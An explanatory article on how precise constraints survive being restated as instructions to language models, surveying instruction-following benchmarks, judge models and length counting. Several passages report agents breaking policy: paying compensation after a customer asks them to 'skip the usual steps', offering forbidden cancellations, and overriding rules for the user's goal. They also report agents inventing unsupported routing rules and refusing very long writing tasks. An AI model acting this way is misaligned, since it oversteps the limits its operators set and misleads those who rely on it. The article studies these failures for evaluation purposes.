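# How much meaning survives when precise constraints are restated as instructions to a language model

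## What a precise constraint is and how its meaning can be lost

People who use language models often start with an exact requirement, such as a limit of 200 words, a ban on naming a competitor, or a refund rule with exceptions. They write the requirement as a sentence, and the model receives only that sentence. Whether the output meets the original requirement depends on what the sentence preserves, how the model interprets it, and whether the model follows that interpretation.

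A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next token, a word or fragment of a word, is to follow. It writes by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. Instruction tuning is a later round of training on requests paired with good responses, which teaches the model to respond to "List three rivers" by listing rivers instead of continuing with more requests. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's messages, usually to set standing rules. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it act, for example by looking up an order or issuing a payment. That software, called the harness, assembles the model's input and carries out the actions specified in its output.

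A program with the line "if days > 30, refuse" refuses on day 31 every time. A language model doesn't execute the same condition in its system prompt as code. The condition shifts the probabilities of what the model writes next, usually in the right direction, but nobody can tell from the wording by how much.

Developers still rely heavily on such sentences. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) examined 1,232 prompt templates from open-source applications, each with at least one explicit requirement on the output, and found that output requirements made up 46.4% of the text on average. It also cites an earlier study of developers' prompts in which over 80% of the output constraints were objectively verifiable, such as required fields, formats, lengths, and words to include or avoid.

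### A refund rule as a formula and as a sentence

A constraint is a requirement exact enough to work as a yes-or-no function, which returns 1 if an output or action satisfies the requirement and 0 if it does not. For "exactly eight words", the function returns 1 when the word count is eight. Even this requires deciding what counts as a word. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) split the complete visible output at spaces and line breaks and count everything, including headings. A checker is a program that computes such a function without a model's judgment. An instruction is the natural-language sentence that tells a model to satisfy the constraint. A restatement is any re-expression of the constraint, from function to sentence or from one sentence to another.

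A constraint on an action also needs the facts of the case. Take a shop that refunds up to $200 within 30 days, does not refund opened items unless they are faulty, and never refunds gift cards. Let *a* be the price in dollars and *d* the number of days since delivery, and let *g*, *o* and *f* stand for "is a gift card", "is opened" and "is faulty". The shop may pay a refund exactly when

(*a* ≤ 200) ∧ (*d* ≤ 30) ∧ ¬*g* ∧ (¬*o* ∨ *f*)

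where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The last bracket carries the exception: an item passes if it is unopened, or if it is faulty, or both. A fault does nothing for a gift card, because ¬*g* stands outside that bracket and must hold regardless.

The rule might become this instruction: "Refund purchases of up to $200 within 30 days. Do not refund opened items unless they are faulty. Never refund gift cards." Here are the results of applying both versions to four cases.

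| Case | Formula | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| $80 headphones, opened, one side silent, day 12 | 1 | Refund |
| $80 headphones, opened, working, day 12 | 0 | Refuse |
| $50 gift card, code does not work, day 3 | 0 | Refuse |
| $60 kettle, unopened, ordered 1 March, delivered 3 March, returned 2 April | 1 | Unclear |

The kettle comes back 30 days after delivery and 32 days after the order. The formula gives a definite answer because its author chose "≤" and defined *d* from delivery. The instruction doesn't specify whether day 30 counts or when the counting starts. "Up to $200" is also ambiguous. Under the formula, a customer with an unopened $260 coffee machine gets nothing, but a reasonable clerk could read the phrase as a cap on the payment and pay $200. Each of these three ambiguities has two readings, so the same three sentences can fairly be read as eight different functions, all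 of which give the same answers on the first three rows of the table.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification. Wording is ambiguous when it has more than one possible meaning, as "up to $200" does. A request is underspecified when its wording and the available context together cannot settle which actions the user intended. The missing start date leaves the instruction underspecified, but a line elsewhere in the system prompt that defines the return window would fix this without changing the instruction.

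Writing the rule as code forces someone to make these choices, but two people may make them differently. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability* recounts an older experiment in which 52 programmers separately automated a speed limit, using the same sensor record of an hour-long commute. Their programs issued anything from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor sample above the limit. Although the limit and the speed were both numbers, the programmers had to decide for themselves whether a minute of speeding was one offence or many. Robohub's account of the experiment adds a further choice, between the letter of the law and an intent that tolerates minor infractions. A formula is only as exact as the definitions of its inputs, which in the shop's case include who decides that the headphones are faulty.

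### When the sentence no longer fixes the rule

The kettle example shows the first of three ways a constraint can lose its meaning. The instruction no longer determines the answer, so no reader can recover the answer from the words alone.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured the effect of this loss by deliberately damaging task descriptions. They ran 48 computer tasks on five models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3), with each model in four harnesses. When the constraints were fully stated, 98.7% of runs complied with them. Compliance fell to 46.6% when the wording left a constraint's scope or application open, and to 4.7% when the relevant restrictions were absent. The checkers applied the original constraint to every run, even when the agent hadn't been told about it, so the 4.7% figure reflects how often agents met an unstated constraint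 by accident and isn't evidence of disobedience. The more worrying result for rule-writers is that agents completed the tasks about equally often in the three conditions (77.0%, 72.3% and 77.5%), so task completion doesn't reveal whether a constraint was lost.

Agents mostly did not ask for clarification, though a new employee who found the refund rule unclear probably would. Huang and colleagues estimate that even if every clarifying question the agents asked had been fully answered, compliance would have risen only to 50.8% with ambiguous constraints and 9.4% with missing ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026), whose tests included Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, describes five cases in which the right action depended on the meaning of a verb such as "finalize", which can mean saving a document or sending it. No model pointed out the double meaning in any of them.

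Restating a rule can also hide a gap in it. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) had seven models each build a customer-support agent from a company's documents. From one set of documents they deleted the clause that assigned a certain type of request to a team, so the correct response was to leave the team field alone or hand the ticket to a person. All seven builders wrote a plausible team into the agent's files anyway, so anyone who read only the finished agent's instructions would have found a definite rule. In 57 of 70 attempts at the affected tickets, the request ended up with one team that the current documents did not support. Eight attempts passed, but those agents had not noticed the gap either; they had postponed the decision until they had collected more details.

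### Telling a misreading from a failure to act

Suppose the instruction is sound and the agent still refunds the working headphones. It may have misread the rule, perhaps by taking "unless they are faulty" to cover any customer who complains, or it may have read the rule correctly and paid anyway. The shop loses $80 either way, but a clearer sentence might fix a misreading and would do little for an agent that already judges the case correctly. Three tests on the same set of cases distinguish these possibilities.

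The first test is with human readers. Several people read the instruction and rule on each case, including some on the boundary, without seeing the formula. If they disagree about the kettle, the sentence has lost some of the formula's meaning. If they agree with one another but not with the formula, the sentence conveys a different rule. Devanathan and colleagues ran a similar check before releasing their tickets, in which human reviewers confirmed that the documents and the customer's details led to a single outcome.

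The model then answers questions about the same cases, without having to act on them. If people's verdicts follow the formula and the model's do not, the model has misread the instruction. "Misread" here describes only the pattern of verdicts, not what happens inside the model. The most informative cases are pairs that differ in one fact, such as the working and the silent headphones, or the flight delays of 179 and 180 minutes that Devanathan and colleagues include, because a model that always pays or always refuses gets one case in each pair wrong.

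Finally, the model acts on the cases with real tools, and an observer compares its actions with its verdicts. If the verdict is right but the action is wrong, the model has failed to carry out the rule.

Few studies run all three tests, and Zhan and colleagues ran only the first and the last. All five of their human judges agreed that "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" both require exactly N words. Yet compliance across eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, was 12.2 percentage points lower with the second sentence. Ambiguity to human readers cannot explain that difference. Since nobody asked the models to judge finished answers against each sentence, the result does not show whether the models misread the instruction or failed to carry it out.

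In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared agents' answers about a rule with their actions. They showed agents an arbitrary rule in a video demonstration, such as which items to select or in what order to stack objects. Before the first action, they asked the model a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate copy of the conversation, and the answer never reached the copy that did the task. On computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions correctly and succeeded in 57.7% of the matching runs. On tasks with a simulated robot, it answered 98.0% correctly and succeeded in 19.6% of the runs.

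Those gaps overstate how much of the rule is lost. A robot run can fail because the gripper drops a block, whatever the rule, and picking the right option from a list is easier than applying a rule unprompted during a long job. A fairer estimate would compare each task with one that takes as much work but whose rule requires nothing unusual. The refund example mostly avoids this problem because paying and not paying each take a single step.

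Devanathan and colleagues tested a similar case with a simulated airline that owes compensation for a cancelled flight only if it gave less than 72 hours' notice. A customer whose flight the airline had cancelled five days ahead asks the agent to "skip the usual steps" and pay. Every agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In 31 attempts the agent's files contained the rule, and in 23 of those the agent still paid. One agent that refused had calculated the interval as 119 hours and compared it with the limit. The difficulty of the action cannot explain the failures, since issuing a credit takes one command. But the researchers did not ask the agents that paid whether this customer qualified, so some may have misapplied the rule and others may never have consulted it.

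An agent can state a rule correctly and still not follow it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent that correctly told a customer that basic economy tickets are non-refundable, then offered to cancel the booking anyway, with a $100 certificate as a gesture of goodwill. The agent never issued the cancellation command, so the benchmark, which checked the final state of the database, gave the conversation full marks. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in twelve open models. When the agents broke a rule in a company document, they had nearly always seen its text beforehand, and in most of the runs the researchers examined closely, the agent had written the rule down. It usually gave the user's goal as its reason for breaking the rule. Failure to carry out a rule can therefore mean either that the agent did the work badly or that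 it put another aim ahead of the rule.

### Why "how much survives" has no single percentage

Any percentage for how well a rule survived restatement depends on the cases used to measure it. Let *D* be a collection of cases and *S*(*D*) the share of them in which the agent's action matches the constraint. The choice of *D* can decide the result. Suppose an agent has lost the words "unless they are faulty" and refuses every opened item. If *D* is all the requests at a shop where 2 in every 100 concern opened, faulty goods that qualify for a refund, the agent is right 98% of the time. If *D* is only the requests like the one for the broken headphones, it is right 0% of the time.

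Counting the surviving clauses does not measure how much meaning survives. An agent that loses the gift-card clause still has three of the formula's four conditions, but the loss matters a good deal in a shop that sells little besides gift cards and not at all in one that sells none.

Published figures also vary with what the researchers count. When Huang and colleagues left the constraints out, agents finished 77.5% of the runs, complied in 4.7%, and did both in none. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra three alternative rules for each of 37 computer tasks. It succeeded on 48.6%, 48.6% and 75.7% of the tasks under the separate rules, and on 37.8% under all three. Zhan and colleagues argue against measuring robustness with a single number, because a change of wording that lowered compliance with word counts raised it on a formatting test. Checkers also introduce error. An audit in *Large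 Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) traced about a tenth of recorded failures to discrepancies in the checkers.

Some errors also do more harm than others. In *S*, refunding a gift card and refusing a refund for broken headphones each count as one mistake, though the first may invite fraud and the second may break a promise to a customer. A shop deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds needs the rates of wrong refunds and wrong refusals separately, along with the model, the sentence and the cases that produced them.

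## How compliance with instructions is tested

To measure such rates, a tester needs a way to decide whether each output satisfied the constraint. People can check the outputs, but they are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. Another language model can check them quickly but may make mistakes. A program is quick and gives the same result every time, but it works only for constraints that code can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that uses programs to check 25 types of constraint. It became the most popular test of exact instruction following.

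### What an IFEval score measures

IFEval consists of 541 prompts, each an ordinary request with one or more constraints attached. The 25 types of constraint include word counts (at least, at most or around a number), required and forbidden words, numbers of paragraphs or bullet points, JSON output, capital letters only, no commas, and a fixed closing phrase. The researchers added one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request such as "write an essay". They then used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations and to rephrase the remaining prompts, so that models would not benefit from familiarity with one phrasing. Finally, they edited the prompts by hand.

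One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and in what year, and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The sample answer gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 in about a dozen words, and passes. It would also pass with the wrong inventor because the checker only counts words, so a model can score high on IFEval while giving bad answers.

Even simple checkers make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the output contains extra asterisks, and a program that looks for the exact characters rejects it. They therefore score every output in two ways. Strict scoring applies the checker to the output as it stands. Loose scoring applies it to eight versions of the output, one unchanged and the others with the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or some combination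 of these removed, and accepts the output if any version passes.

Loose scoring passes an answer that would otherwise fail because it opens with "Sure, here it is:" before the correct JSON, but it also passes some answers that should fail. Suppose a shop wants a product description of at most 50 words, and the model writes a six-word opening line followed by 48 words of description. The output has 54 words, but it passes because it has only 48 without its first line.

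Results also depend on how the tester adds up the verdicts. Let there be *N* prompts, let prompt *i* carry *m*ᵢ constraints, and let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the output satisfies constraint *j* of prompt *i* and 0 if it does not. Then

constraint-level accuracy = (Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ *m*ᵢ)

prompt-level accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (Πⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ)

The first formula gives the share of all constraints that the outputs satisfy. In the second, the product Πⱼ is 1 only when the output satisfies every constraint in its prompt, so the whole prompt counts as failed if one constraint is missed. Suppose the shop asks two models for three descriptions, each with a word limit, a ban on naming competitors and a required closing line.

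| | Kettle | Headphones | Coffee machine | Constraint-level | Prompt-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 6/9 = 67% | 0/3 = 0% |
| Model B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6/9 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% |

A shop that publishes only faultless descriptions can use two of Model B's and none of Model A's.

IFEval yields four scores because it measures accuracy by prompt and by constraint, each under strict and loose scoring. In 2023 GPT-4's prompt-level accuracy was 76.9% under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring, and its constraint-level accuracy was 83.6% and 85.4%. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports only the strict prompt-level score, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, which would put GPT-4 at 81.3%. Names for the scores also vary. Zhou and colleagues call constraint-level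 accuracy "instruction-level", but *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses the abbreviation "ins" for the prompt-level score. Published IFEval figures can therefore be compared only after checking that they use the same measure.

### Why a high IFEval score is no longer informative

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval, failing about 22 of 541 prompts. With so few prompts, sampling error is roughly 1.7 percentage points either way, so the test can hardly distinguish GPT-5 from a better model. Some of the failures may also be the checkers' mistakes.

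Much smaller models have now nearly matched the top score. In autumn 2026, the tracking site LLM Reference listed a top score of 96.8%. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, was just below it, with a score of 96.66% reported by its developer, Liquid AI. Few people would trust LFM3-1.7B to follow a complicated refund policy because of that score.

IFEval's constraint types have been public since 2023, and developers train on them. Nvidia made training data for Nemotron-4 340B by combining synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list, according to the model's technical report, which Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) cite in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. A model may therefore have been trained to leave out commas on many thousands of examples, and its score would reveal little about how well it follows rules it wasn't trained on.

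### Constraints the models have not practised

Pyatkin and colleagues built a benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new constraints and a checker for each. Some of the constraints came from people who use language models, and the researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. One constraint requires two statements for every question, another requires each sentence to be a fixed number of words longer than the last, and a third allows only words whose length is a prime number. Most of the 300 prompts combine one or two of these constraints with a real user's previously unreleased request. Human annotators checked that each request was compatible with its constraints.

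GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval but only 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit, learning IFEval's particular constraints rather than a skill that carries over to new ones.

The drop alone doesn't prove this, because IFBench is also harder. The researchers deliberately chose challenging constraints, and even a careful human writer would struggle to write a paragraph using only words whose lengths are prime numbers. A training experiment gives better evidence because it changes only the numbers in the constraints, not their types. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did consistently worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on the tested range. IFEval therefore measures familiarity, at least in part. Calling all 58 of IFBench's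 constraints "unseen" is also slightly inaccurate, since one asks for a number of words between a minimum and a maximum, which is close to IFEval's word limits.

Models have since improved a great deal on IFBench. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 (Medium) had the highest score, 83.3%, in the *IFBench Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed with 82.9%. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, these are loose, prompt-level scores averaged over five attempts at each of 294 questions. They may not be exactly comparable with the 2025 results, but differences in scoring are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

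Like IFEval, IFBench no longer distinguishes the leading models well, and Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it for that reason when it revised its overall index of model intelligence in June. A model can rank near the top of IFBench without ranking near the top overall. MiniMax-M3, for example, scored 44 on the revised index, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56. IFBench has 294 questions, so its margin of error can be as large as four points either way, and the 0.4-point gap between first and second place is too small to show which model is better. It is unclear why scores have clustered around 83% rather than closer to 100%. The remaining questions may be unusually hard, or the checkers may reject some defensible answers.

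### When a model does the judging

Both benchmarks leave out most of what a shop would want from a customer-service reply, such as a polite tone, attention to the complaint, and no promises beyond the policy. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many real constraints have no easily verifiable answer and that their own can seem contrived. For constraints that code can't check, testers usually write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and ask a language model to judge each one. FollowBench, which *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* uses alongside IFEval and IFBench, similarly relies on a strong model to judge responses. Its constraints cover content, situation, style, format and examples, and become progressively more difficult.

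The verdicts of language models that judge compliance also need testing. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* introduced an early benchmark for this, LLMBar, which contains 419 pairs of outputs. One output in each pair follows the instruction, while the other does not but may have deceptively attractive qualities. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports that style misled the judges, and extends the testing to individual constraints.

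Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, wrote responses to 141 instructions containing 653 constraints. Human annotators labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no" for whether the response met it, and they agreed closely on a shared sample. Seven models then judged the same responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, matching the human label for 85.8% of the constraints. A judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 85.0%, because the annotators had marked 555 of the 653 constraints "yes". GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored below 85.0%.

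These judges are still more useful than one that always answers "yes", because they catch some violations. Macro-F1 reflects this difference. For each label, F1 combines the share of the judge's uses of the label that were right with the share of true cases it found. Macro-F1 averages the three F1 scores equally, so the rare labels count as much as the common one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with step-by-step reasoning scored highest, at 0.637, whereas always answering "yes" would score about 0.31. The judges were weakest on partly satisfied constraints, which they marked "yes" more often than "partial".

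The judge models were also inconsistent. When Lee, Koh and colleagues asked for the same verdicts five times, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave at least one differing answer on 14.7% of the constraints, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning did so on 2.9%. Reordering or reformatting the judge's prompt without altering any constraint changed 2.9% of verdicts for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.5% for the small Llama 3.2 3B. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for every model the researchers ran with and without it, but it made some of them less consistent.

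Newer judges may do better. But as the models being judged improve, violations become rarer, so a judge that passes every reply becomes more accurate. A tester should therefore measure what share of real violations a judge catches and how often it flags compliant replies. Suppose 10 of 100 replies break a rule, and a judge catches six of them and wrongly flags five compliant ones. Its count of 11 violations is close to the true 10, but it missed four violations, and almost half of the replies it flagged were compliant.

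### Rules scattered across a coding agent's instructions

In IFEval and IFBench, the constraint is in the user's message. A coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for a programmer, also gets rules from other sources. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) places rules in five locations: the system prompt, the descriptions of the agent's tools, the descriptions of reusable skills, a project file that sets out coding conventions, and the user's messages. Each rule goes only where it might plausibly appear in practice. For instance, a rule about naming branches (parallel versions of the code) can go in the project file but not in a tool's description.

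The benchmark has 60 coding jobs, each with several user messages and 25 to 35 rules. Each of twelve models did every job three times. For each rule in each run, the evaluators recorded a pass, a failure, or "not applicable" if the agent had no opportunity to follow or break the rule. Claude Opus 4.7 satisfied 85.9% of the applicable rules, the most of any model. GPT-5.5 satisfied 83.1%, and StepFun-3.5 came last with 72.1%.

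An agent can comply with a rule without being influenced by it. If it always writes a short summary when it finishes, a rule that requires a short summary will seem to work perfectly. Huang, Que and colleagues therefore ran nine models on jobs with the rule withheld, to see what agents did by default. Where those runs were inconclusive, they relied largely on existing human labels. They then scored the rules that go against the default separately. Every model did worse on these, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped to 78.6%, and GLM-5.1 scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5, though it had scored lower on the full set of rules. The second score is more relevant to someone writing a rule, since there is little reason to write down what the agent would do anyway.

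The percentages are uncertain because a GPT-5.2 judge contributed to 86.8% of the verdicts. In an earlier audit, it agreed with human reviewers 69.0% of the time. When another judge replaced it on a small sample of 116 verdicts, the two agreed only 62.1% of the time, not far above chance. The finding that models score lower on rules that go against the default is more trustworthy. All twelve models show the drop, and it grows to 13.1 points on average when only programs check compliance, although those verdicts cover a different mix of rules.

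These results can't show whether a rule works better in one location than another, because the different locations held different rules. To compare locations, Huang, Que and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with nine older models. They put conflicting rules in two locations, then swapped them, and used only programs to check which rule the agent had followed. On average, agents followed rules in the system prompt, the project file and the user's message equally often, rules in tool descriptions less often, and rules in skill descriptions least often. The experiment used only four pairs of conflicting rules, and only six of the nine models showed exactly this order. The findings suggest that an important rule shouldn't appear only in a skill description, but they don't measure how often agents obey such a rule when nothing conflicts with it.

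### Choosing a test for a particular rule

General benchmarks can help eliminate weak models, but a shop still has to test its own rule. It should use a program wherever one will do. One instruction in MCJudgeBench requires two sentences without the letter "e", and a line of code can check this more reliably than any judge. When an instruction concerns an action, a program can inspect the result. In AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests that Artificial Analysis runs, programs examine simulated business applications after the agent has finished. They check objectives, which the agent had to make true, and guardrails, which were true at the start and had to stay true. In the refund example, refunding the faulty headphones would be an objective, and not refunding the gift card would be a guardrail.

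However, a database doesn't record everything. The airline agent offered a forbidden cancellation but didn't carry it out, so the offer didn't appear in the database. The shop may therefore still need a judge to read the messages. It should first test that judge on replies that people have already labelled, including plenty that break the rule.

The choice between averaging the verdicts and requiring every constraint to hold depends on how serious a single failure would be. If an employee will correct each product description anyway, the average, called constraint-level accuracy, indicates how much work is left. If the descriptions go straight onto the website, the better measure is prompt-level accuracy, which counts only outputs that meet every constraint and can be far lower. Harness-IF produced about 17 pass-or-fail verdicts per run. An agent that satisfies 85.9% of its rules would satisfy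 all 17 only about 8% of the time if its failures were independent of one another. They probably aren't, but the calculation shows that an agent can have a high average and still complete few runs without a failure. AutomationBench-AA combines the two approaches, giving partial credit for objectives but no credit if the agent breaks a guardrail. Whichever method the shop chooses, it should leave out cases where a rule didn't apply.

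Testing one wording of the rule is enough if the shop writes the system prompt once and never changes it. If customers or employees will phrase the request themselves, the test needs several versions. Dong and colleagues gave models groups of ten related prompts that varied in phrasing, numbers and added requests, and counted a group as passed only if the model passed all ten. By that measure, GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to about 78%.

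Repeated runs can reveal differences between agents with the same average score. Suppose two agents each decide 90% of refund cases correctly. The first gets the same 90% right on every run and the other 10% wrong. The second has a 90% chance of being right on each case in each run. If a case counts only when all five runs are correct, the first agent still scores 90%, but the second scores 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The first agent's mistakes are easy to find and may come from one badly worded clause. The second could get any case wrong on any run, and a single run would not distinguish it from the first. Artificial Analysis averages the five attempts for IFBench but requires all five to succeed in its test of data analysis.

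The tester has to define what the program counts. If customers will see the words "Sure, here is your description", those words are part of the answer and strict scoring is the right choice. If the shop's software removes the first line before publication, loose scoring is more accurate, though checking the text after the removal is better still. Word limits also need a definition. Most people would count five words in "A full-size kettle – 1.7 L". A program that splits the text at spaces counts six, because the dash stands alone, and one that counts unbroken runs of letters and digits counts seven. The instruction should give the model the same definition that the checker uses, because otherwise a response that meets the limit by a sensible count may still fail.

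## Numeric limits

A model asked for 200 words may write 188 or 215, even when the instruction and the checker count words the same way. Both texts meet a maximum of 220 but fail "exactly 200". "Around 200" isn't a constraint until a margin is specified. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, allow a margin of ten words on word targets but none on sentence targets.

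### Why an exact count is harder than a maximum

Suppose the lengths of a model's texts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten words, so about two thirds fall within ten words of the average. The share that satisfies each constraint then depends on the average length.

| Constraint | Average of 180 words | Average of 200 words | Average of 220 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 200 | under 1% | 4% | under 1% |
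| 180 to 220 | 52% | 96% | 52% |
| At most 200 | 98% | 52% | 3% |
| At least 200 | 3% | 52% | 98% |

A model can satisfy a maximum or minimum word count almost every time by aiming 20 words inside the limit. A margin doesn't help with an exact count, because the model has to reduce how much its length varies, which means keeping track of the total while it writes.

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese. It combined the tasks with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese) and with three kinds of limit, "equal to", "at most" and "at least". It scored each output from 0 to 100. On exact targets, a text 10% too short scores 61 and one 10% too long scores 82, on the reasoning that a user can delete the excess. Only o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 60 or more on exact targets.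 Nineteen models averaged above 90 on maximums, and six did so on minimums.

GPT-4o scored 97.0 on maximums, 72.6 on minimums and 49.1 on exact targets. High scores on maximums partly reflect models' tendency to stop early. A model that rarely writes more than 1,000 words will satisfy "at most 8,192" whether or not the limit has any effect on it. Testing a maximum below the model's usual length would show whether the limit works.

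Models don't reliably leave a margin, either. Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with word limits and varied only the relation ("at least", "at most" or "around") and the number, which ran from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. They gave the resulting 10,944 prompts, covering 76 targets, to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail, even though every text that satisfies the first limit also satisfies the second. The model may be treating the number as a length to aim for rather than only as a ceiling, which would put it in the middle column of the table, where small shifts in length change many results. Some of the failures may also be due to chance, since any change to a prompt can lead to a different text. "Around" was the most sensitive of the three relations, as its two-sided limit would suggest.

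### Characters, words and sentences

Tokens don't correspond one-to-one with characters or words, so even an exact count of the tokens a model had written would not give its word count. Sentences are easier to track because there are fewer of them and punctuation shows where they end. A 200-word text might have only twelve sentences.

The pass rates that Mao and Chen report for exact counts follow this order in all seven models they tested.

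| Model | Characters | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1% | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.8% | 80.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.2% | 87.2% | 95.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 32.3% | 46.7% | 70.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.8% | 48.6% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.5% | 37.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 24.1% | 47.8% | 66.9% |
| All seven pooled | 53.5% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

Exact character counts had the lowest pooled pass rate of the benchmark's constraint types, and exact word counts had the second lowest. The third lowest rate was 73.2%, for a rule that fixes the first word of a paragraph identified by number and so requires counting paragraphs. Requiring a fixed number of list items was not among the five hardest types.

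Mao and Chen suggest that training explains the difficulty with characters. Developers train on IFEval's constraint types, which include word counts but not exact character counts, so models may get little practice with characters. This is plausible, but none of IFEval's word limits is exact, so models don't get direct practice with exact word counts either. The order in the table is also consistent with characters simply being harder to track. Training a model on character counts and seeing whether the gap closed would help separate the two explanations. GPT-5.5's 90.1% shows that writing in tokens doesn't make exact character counts impossible.

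Developers have changed their advice too. An early version of Anthropic's *Reducing latency*, from the time of the Claude 3 models, recommended limiting sentences or paragraphs rather than words, because models count in tokens. The version that recommends Claude Haiku 5.5 drops this advice and only suggests asking for shorter responses and setting max_tokens, a hard limit on the number of tokens in the response, which can cut the text off mid-sentence.

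### How a model keeps count

A language model has no running word count like the one a word processor keeps, so it has to work out how much it has written from the preceding text as it chooses each token.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines when it continues text of a fixed width. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last break and estimates the line width from earlier lines. Attention heads, which combine information from different places in the text, compare the two numbers to estimate how much room is left. The model then breaks the line if the next word won't fit. When the researchers replaced the internal count with one for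 a different position, the model changed where it broke the line, which shows that the count influences the output.

The model's internal character count is approximate. Classifiers that read it from an early layer were typically off by five characters. Later components refine the estimate of the remaining space, and a line break only requires knowing whether one more word fits, whereas a headline of exactly 60 characters requires an exact count. The model also received no written instruction about line width, so it isn't clear that an instruction to use 60 characters would engage the same mechanism.

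Some counting errors arise after the model has worked out the right number. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open models, all from 2024 or early 2025, to count the items in lists of three to fifteen. Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one, while Llama 3.1 70B tended to count too few. The researchers then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the true count from the model's internal values. When a model's answer was wrong, the probe was still right 85% to 96% of the time. All seven models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, although each string took about four times as many tokens, so tokens weren't the main problem. The strings were also easier to tell apart, however. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations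 and Outputs* (2026) likewise traces errors in counting repeated tokens to how the model turns its internal count into an answer.

These results may not extend to a 400-word summary. The probe didn't work for counts outside the range it was fitted on. Xiao and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and two small Qwen3 models to estimate the length of summaries the models had written, and the errors grew with the length of the text.

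A model also has some information about length before it starts writing. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe could partly predict the length of a finished response from the model's internal values at the first token. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scaling particular units in the lower layers makes the output longer or shorter. An early plan like this could get a text to roughly the right length without any counting, which would fit the finding that models do much better on loose limits than on exact ones.

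### Targets of thousands of words

Language models fail at very long texts in ways that small counting errors don't explain. In LIFEBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 81 at 256 words to 37 at 2,048, and no model consistently scored above 40 on exact targets of 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, more than a tenth of outputs on average avoided the task, for example by ending early or refusing to write so much.

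Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also asked the models to add a word count to the end of each text. The counts tended to be too low when the text exceeded a short limit and too high when it fell short of a long one. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the number in the instruction even when its text was a different length. A model's own word count therefore cannot replace a checker.

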